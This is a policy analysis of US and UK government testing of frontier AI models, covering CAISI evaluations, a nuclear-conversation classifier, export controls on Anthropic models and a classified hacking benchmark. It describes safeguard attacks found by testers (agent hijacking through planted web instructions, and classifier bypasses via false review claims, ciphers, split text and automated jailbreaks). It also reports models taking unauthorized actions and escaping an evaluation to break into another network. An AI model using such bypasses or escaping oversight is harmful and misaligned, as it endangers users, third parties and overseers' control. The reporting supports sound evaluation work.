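In section 4(b) of NSPM-11, the White House gave officials 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to write a roadmap for the computing needs of national security agencies. The roadmap is supposed to include high-security AI computing centers and an "AI test range for national security use cases", if Congress provides the money. A test range could check whether a model gives soldiers reliable answers and whether it would help an enemy build a weapon, but the memorandum does not set a priority between them.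 It also does not guarantee that the range will protect companies' model weights, or require officials to publish the roadmap.

In section 5(f), the White House gave the NSA and other agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods at suitable classification levels. A common method would let two agencies compare their results and could spare a company from delivering its weights twice.

The largest reported spending is for the spy agencies. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to buy computing capacity sooner. The request is 450 times the price of MITRE's sandbox, and most of the money would probably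 go toward using AI for intelligence work.

The shortage also affects testing. The newest versions of ChatGPT at the time needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the classified networks had too few, so the CIA and the NSA had trouble testing or using those versions. Anthropic's Mythos could also run on older chips. Money alone cannot fix the shortage quickly, because classified data centers are physically separate from commercial ones, and companies cannot easily convert one into the other. An agency may therefore have the right and the cleared staff to test a new model but lack a secure machine that can run it.

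### Commercial AI near nuclear weapons work

The nuclear weapons laboratories have the experts, the secrets and some of the computers needed to test a model for nuclear risks. But they are also among the most sensitive places to put something that foreign spies want to steal, as Jacob Wentz warns in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on isolated networks, but scientists also use less protected computers to do research and prepare data. If AI companies' work is on those computers too, hackers looking for commercial secrets might also find information related to nuclear weapons.

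Wentz also worries that the United States could misread a break-in. If Chinese hackers entered an unclassified server at Los Alamos to steal an AI model, American officials might see only that a foreign state was inside a nuclear weapons laboratory and conclude that it was preparing to interfere with the arsenal. They might then retaliate much more strongly than they would for an ordinary theft. Wentz notes that fear of such a response could deter some attackers, but others might target a laboratory's less secure partners.

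The danger is smaller on an isolated machine like Venado than on the ordinary servers where engineers prepare files and write software. A laboratory could reduce it by keeping model weights off those servers and separating companies' work from its own. The government could also test models' biology and hacking skills elsewhere, since only the nuclear questions need nuclear weapons experts.

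## What has government testing of frontier models found?

CAISI tests American models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. NIST said then that the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. The center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work carries the old name.

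CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary and let officials test models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks the ordinary product how to break into a water company's network and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard works but not whether the model knows the answer. A version without safeguards shows what a user could get by bypassing them.

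Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. CAISI needs their expertise because its own budget is small. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. NIST's announcement gave no results and no breakdown by company. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, responded that CAISI should publish what it is testing for, "not just who it's testing with", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Since May 5, CAISI has published at least three more evaluations, all of Chinese models. Few results for American models are public. The exceptions include joint US-British evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an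 upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which UK AISI published in late 2024.

It is also unclear how many of the tests were classified. NIST wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", which means only that such tests are possible, but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" in such environments. NIST did not say that any of the 40 evaluations had been classified, and it later removed its announcement. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary to ask why CAISI had removed documents about the agreements.

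### A classifier for nuclear conversations

A project that Anthropic and the NNSA began in April 2024 provides better evidence of testers using secret knowledge. It examined whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming the models in what Anthropic calls "a secure environment". Anthropic's account doesn't include the questions the staff asked or how well Claude answered them.

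The NNSA then wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, much as an agency writes a tear line. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and benign.

The NNSA could not share classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations with the government, so Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones for testing the classifier (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined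 the classifier and repeated the process.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2 percent of prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that the remaining 5.2 percent of harmful prompts passed as benign.

From these figures, we can work out roughly how many of the prompts were harmful. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, so:

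share of prompts that were harmful × 5.2% = 3.8%

The share of harmful prompts is therefore about 73 percent. In a set of 300 prompts, 219 would be harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Getting all 81 harmless prompts right is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 percent of harmless conversations would still have a 5 percent chance of doing so.

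Even a low rate of false alarms can make most flags wrong in real use, because harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones. If people have 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics and ten dangerous ones, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones produces 1,000 false alarms and catches nine or ten real cases, so about 99 percent of its flags are wrong. The test score may also be too high if Anthropic had already used the test prompts to refine the classifier.

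When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of real Claude traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about current events, during a period of news about the Middle East and nuclear weapons. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts. They did not know it was running, so this was a useful blind test. Anthropic does not describe catching an outsider trying to build a weapon, and does not say how many conversations the classifier flagged.

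Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The company did not compare the classifier with one built only from published sources, so we can't calculate how much the NNSA's classified information added. The NNSA's help in checking the labels was still probably valuable.

### Attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

In September 2025, both companies described how CAISI and UK AISI had tried to defeat their defenses.

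CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. It found two previously unknown security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

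From May to August 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI retrained some of its classifiers, changed how it enforced its policies and closed gaps that could let dangerous material through unchecked.

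These tests were easier than a real attack. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some protections, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that looked for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers therefore found some failures that an ordinary criminal would probably have missed. By the end, they needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak. They also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

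Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block attempts to misuse Claude. As Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts, the testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew when an attack was getting closer to success. They found several kinds of weakness:

- A false statement that a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the classifiers. Anthropic patched this.
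- Ciphers and substituted characters could disguise a harmful request. Anthropic improved its detection of them.
- Harmful text could get through in harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic adjusted its filters.
- One universal jailbreak hid whole exchanges from the classifiers. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards to deal with the entire class of attack.

The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically. It turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic was still using to strengthen its defenses when it published its account.

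Both companies had an interest in making the cooperation look productive, but the government institutes supported their accounts. NIST wrote that the companies' posts described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work, and UK AISI also directed readers to the posts. The companies did not say how many flaws remained unfixed.

Such clear responses to outside testing may be unusual. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and other evaluators published between March 2023 and August 2026. In these reports, 179 findings met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86 percent), the company had not publicly linked any specific and proportionate response to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so the actual response rate could be much higher.

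### Public evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has been more open about models from China. The results below cover about a year.

| Model | Date | CAISI's main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | The best US model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading US models |
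| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to a US model released six months earlier, and in hacking to one released four months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well behind the best US models |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | The best open-weight model at hacking |

The first two rows come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, and the third from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The GLM-5.2 result is in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

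To estimate how far one model is behind another, CAISI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Its method draws on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. Solving a hard task counts for more than solving an easy one. The scores have this relationship to the odds of solving a task:

odds of the stronger model ÷ odds of the weaker model = 10^(difference in score ÷ 400)

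If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve it 91 percent of the time, while one 200 points higher would solve it 76 percent of the time. CAISI then looks for the date when the best American models had the same score as the Chinese model. The measured lag depends on which tasks CAISI includes, so a model can be six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking.

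In one part of their joint evaluation of Kimi K3, CAISI and UK AISI tested whether the model could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

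The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so success does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

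The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. An ordinary criminal using those models would face the safeguards, so the comparison understates how useful Kimi K3 would be to that person relative to the American models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. CAISI had found a similar contrast in 2025, when DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

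Outsiders can check some of these results because most of the models are open-weight. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, 2026, and Anthropic released its own 12 days later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but a skeptical researcher could download GLM-5.3 and repeat the experiment. CAISI's full 21-page report on GLM-5.2 includes NIST's descriptions of the benchmarks and test set-up. However, some of the tests CAISI used on DeepSeek were private, including some it built with other federal agencies, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

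The government also publishes results selectively. The commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", and the government has less to lose from embarrassing a Chinese company than from embarrassing an American one that lends it unreleased models. As the AI Action Plan had asked, the DeepSeek evaluation tested for Chinese government propaganda. Khanna wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such results by August 2026.

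The White House also reportedly blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments. In June, Republican senator Ted Budd argued in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that more of the center's research would help American developers of models and benchmarks. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes the GLM-5.3 assessment and later guidance on how to run tests, so the Associated Press was too sweeping when it reported in November, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether.

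### What Senator Warner said about Mythos

On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all" of the government's classified systems within hours. No government agency had publicly confirmed this when IBTimes UK published *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

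US officials later gave a narrower account, saying that Mythos had found flaws quickly but had not exploited them, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026) cites an Associated Press report that Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive government systems during a testing exercise. Anthropic was working with intelligence agencies at the time.

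The two accounts differ because finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it. If a program mishandles a certain kind of file, for example, an attacker still has to reach the program, deliver the file and get past any other defenses. Mythos could do this with some ordinary software, and UK AISI's evaluation in April had already shown that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Warner's version is therefore possible, but the public evidence supports only the officials' version.

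Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* argues that Mythos probably attacked copies of the systems, rather than live ones, in an authorized exercise. Using copies would be sensible, but the claim is a guess. Classified networks have no direct connection to the internet, so Mythos presumably started with access that a foreign hacker would first have to gain.

An outsider would need to know how many systems the NSA tested, what access Mythos had, and how many of the flaws were both new and serious to judge the result. Knowing how long a good human team would have taken would also help. The government has a strong reason to keep most of this secret, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help the spies the test was meant to guard against. It could more safely publish the number of flaws after repairing them.

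The day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5. The department cited an undisclosed security concern that officials later described as a narrow jailbreak finding, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026). That finding concerned safeguards, so the order is not evidence for or against what Warner had said about Mythos breaking into classified systems.

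### What did the companies not know already?

The flaws in ChatGPT Agent and in Anthropic's classifiers are the clearest examples of government testers finding something the companies had missed. OpenAI put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, yet UK AISI's reports still led to changes. The testers seem to have relied on skill and unusual access rather than classified intelligence. A good private security firm with the same access might have found some of the same flaws, so these results are stronger evidence for outside testing than for classified testing.

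The NNSA could assess models' answers to nuclear questions in a way that a private firm could not, because the law restricts the knowledge needed to judge them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, argued more broadly that companies cannot run national security evaluations on their own.

It is less clear that officials have discovered a dangerous ability that an American model's developer had overlooked. Anthropic had withheld Mythos because of its hacking skill. The company could not have known how the model would perform against classified systems, so the NSA's exercise probably revealed mainly the weakness of the government's own software.

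Government testers have also discovered dangers by accident. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its hacking tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute changed its testing procedures. OpenAI's own testing had already revealed this danger in July, when its models escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into another organization's network.

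For most of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer learned anything new. CAISI could tell them without revealing dangerous details by publishing how many serious problems it found and how many the developer already knew about.

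## How does the US classified benchmarking framework work?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 ordered a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary arrangement for the developers of the most capable models. The secretaries of the Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) had 60 days to set up both.

The framework uses a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities. Officials also set a threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes the final decision after consulting others, such as the director of CISA. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

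A developer that takes part can do three things:

- Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- Help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

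The 30 days come before the partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing new models.

### The 90-day draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the leaked text. Section 3 of that version is almost identical to section 3 of the final order, except that it would have allowed the government access for up to 90 days.

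The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before its scheduled start, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed the 30-day version.

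The shorter period makes the government's workload more manageable. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If each review takes the full time allowed, the average number under way at once is:

models under review = releases per day × days per review

Officials would have six models to examine at any time with 90-day reviews and only two with 30-day reviews, but they would also have less time to examine each one. In the earlier example of a nuclear test, two experts needed more than eight weeks just to judge the answers. Hacking tests are usually quicker to score because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

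### One model, from first request to release

Suppose the company that Larkfield targeted joins the scheme with its trillion-parameter model. The company wants to give the model to 40 banks and power companies on November 1 and to the public a month later.

In August, the company asks whether the model is covered. The NSA has to test the model to find out, but Trump set no deadline for an answer. The 30-day limit applies only to the later period of access to a covered model. If the NSA takes six weeks to decide and then uses all 30 days, it will have had the model for more than ten weeks.

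The NSA's real benchmark is secret, so imagine one with 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60. The result depends heavily on how many tries the model gets. If it has a 40 percent chance of completing each task on a single try, it will complete about 40 of them. With three independent tries at each task, its chance of completing it at least once is:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 percent

It would then complete about 78 tasks, so the same model could fall well below or well above the threshold. The NSA may have careful rules about this, but the company cannot plan around them unless officials share them. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

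If the NSA decides that the model is covered, the 30 days can begin on October 2. If testers discover on October 20 that the model can break into the software that controls power stations, the company could still release it on schedule, because Section 3 has no pass mark for release and the order attaches no consequence to a bad result. The threshold determines only which models the government examines.

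The order does not explain how to treat safeguards either. The benchmark measures what a model can do, so a model with excellent filters might get the same designation as one with none.

The company and the government then choose the trusted partners. The order provides no criteria or process for resolving a dispute between the two, for example if officials reject ten of the 40 candidates.

If the company thinks the NSA was wrong to designate the model, it has no right of appeal, and under section 5(c) the order creates no rights enforceable in court. It can only stop cooperating and release the model anyway. Section 3(c) seems to protect that choice, but it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

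### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

After Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April, the White House opposed the company's plan to give the model to another 70 organizations, citing national security.

On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped Anthropic look for ways around those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

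Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

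Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company described the jailbreak as a narrow technique in which a user asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that if a jailbreak like that justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable 5 had given users something new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, but the government also had access to the other models, so officials could have repeated the test. Sacks's earlier claim that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's results unless the government had evidence that it has not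 published.

On June 26, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to Bove in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Four days later, Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

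Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls on Anthropic's advanced AI models. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

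### Is using a chatbot an export?

Commerce relied on export control law, which officials normally use to restrict foreign access to goods and technical information. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a license for a particular export and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

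The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains several reasons the legal basis was doubtful. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from a list of countries that includes Russia and China. But the letter covered nearly every foreign national, including a Canadian nurse who asked Fable 5 for help with a spreadsheet. Commerce also cited a law that fits better, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

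The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. If an engineer from France copies the model's weights at Anthropic's American office, the company has clearly released technology to a foreign national, which can count as an export. An ordinary user in Paris receives only text, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules.

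Commerce could reply that access to a model exposes it to distillation, but that possibility alone should not make access an export. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code. A skilled programmer can sometimes do this from the version that customers run, yet export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

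Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a working attack program written by Fable 5 might qualify even if a spreadsheet formula would not. Commerce would then have to explain why it banned both kinds of output. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

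Legion Legaltech sued on June 23 to challenge the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may not need to decide whether it had the power to impose them.

### How voluntary is the scheme?

According to King & Spalding, a law firm, the White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". But the government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch, even though Anthropic had voluntarily let the government help test the model beforehand.

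To end the dispute, Anthropic offered the government much of what section 3 invites developers to provide voluntarily. It promised expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help the testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Some of this continued work that Anthropic had done for nearly two years. But refusing would have been risky, because officials then controlled whether the company could sell its best product.

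In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and postponed the public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9. Around the same time, the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, according to Hale in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July.

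These companies might have cooperated anyway, since OpenAI and Google already had testing agreements with CAISI. OpenAI's delay is better evidence of pressure, because a company in a close race gains little from holding back a finished product. Altman also openly disliked the arrangement.

Whether the government was punishing Anthropic is less clear. In February, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But the government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company.

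Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited trouble by describing its product as if it were a weapon. A published pass mark would have made the dispute easier to judge, because outsiders could have asked whether Fable 5 had failed a test that GPT-5.5 had passed.

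### The framework nobody outside can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The companies reportedly asked to keep running A/B tests (comparisons of product versions) during development without government interference. The White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

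On August 4, White House staff went over the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies, as Forlini reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House announced no agreements afterwards. It decided not to publish the framework, even though only the benchmark and the threshold are classified. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not intend to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

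Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable because a detailed list of hacking tasks would show foreign developers what to aim for, and American developers could train their models to score below the threshold. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure. The White House could publish the NSA's deadline for a decision, or the rules for settling disputes, without helping a hacker.

The framework may fill many of the gaps in the order. Officials expected it to cover confidentiality, protection against insiders, and the government's use of companies' intellectual property. It reportedly excludes open-weight models. Without the text, a developer that was not at the meeting cannot tell whether joining would delay it by a week or three months.

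Five Democratic senators asked for a public version of the framework in August. By early September, the group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the secrecy, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner's open questions included which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

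Neither the White House nor the NSA appears to have named any company that has signed up or any model that the NSA has designated. Companies may have joined quietly, but customers cannot tell whether the model they use has been through the process or what that would mean.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, a few days after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, according to Ruberry in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence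 director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The task force's connection to the benchmarking framework is unclear. Section 3 of the June order gives no specific role to either of the task force's leaders. As intelligence director, Clayton could press the NSA director to share more with developers or to examine more models. The wide list of groups to consult suggests that the task force's job is broader than testing models for hacking skills. Trump would probably have to amend the order to give the task force the final decision on which models are covered.

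### Proposals for compulsory testing

In May, before Trump canceled the first signing, his longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. In early June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Days later, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models without a published standard or an independent assessment.

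In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies or institutes that evaluated models would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws because the wording was not precise enough.

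In November, Amodei set out a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators in their offices. The government could stop risky training rather than wait until a dangerous model was ready for release. After building a much stronger model, a developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

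Under the October draft, Commerce would probably have lost the Fable 5 case. It would have needed to convince a judge that a jailbreak posed an imminent catastrophe, when Anthropic could show that older models produced the same result. This high standard would have protected Anthropic from an arbitrary recall, but it could also prevent officials from stopping a model that was merely likely to cause serious harm, or one whose danger they could not yet prove.

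Trump's order sets no pass mark, consequences or appeal process. A law could add all three and still rely on a secret benchmark. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, but a developer's lawyers would need security clearances to challenge that evidence, and a small company might not have lawyers who could get them in time.

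## How do other governments test models and share secrets?

Britain tests many of the same American models as the United States does and publishes more about them, but it cannot require companies to cooperate. The European Union has that power, but it has no intelligence agency to tell it what to look for.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI opened in November 2023 as part of the science department. Andy Burnham abolished that department after becoming prime minister in July 2026, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The journalist James Ball warned in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) that Burnham had spread AI policy so thinly that nobody might be able to grasp it. The institute may still have gained from the move, because the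 Cabinet Office also houses the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses secret reports for ministers.

The institute has over a hundred technical experts, according to AI minister Kanishka Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Its main link to the spy agencies is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ (Britain's counterpart to the NSA) that advises companies and the public on cyber defense. The NCSC helps the institute design hacking tests, and the two are working out how Britain should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

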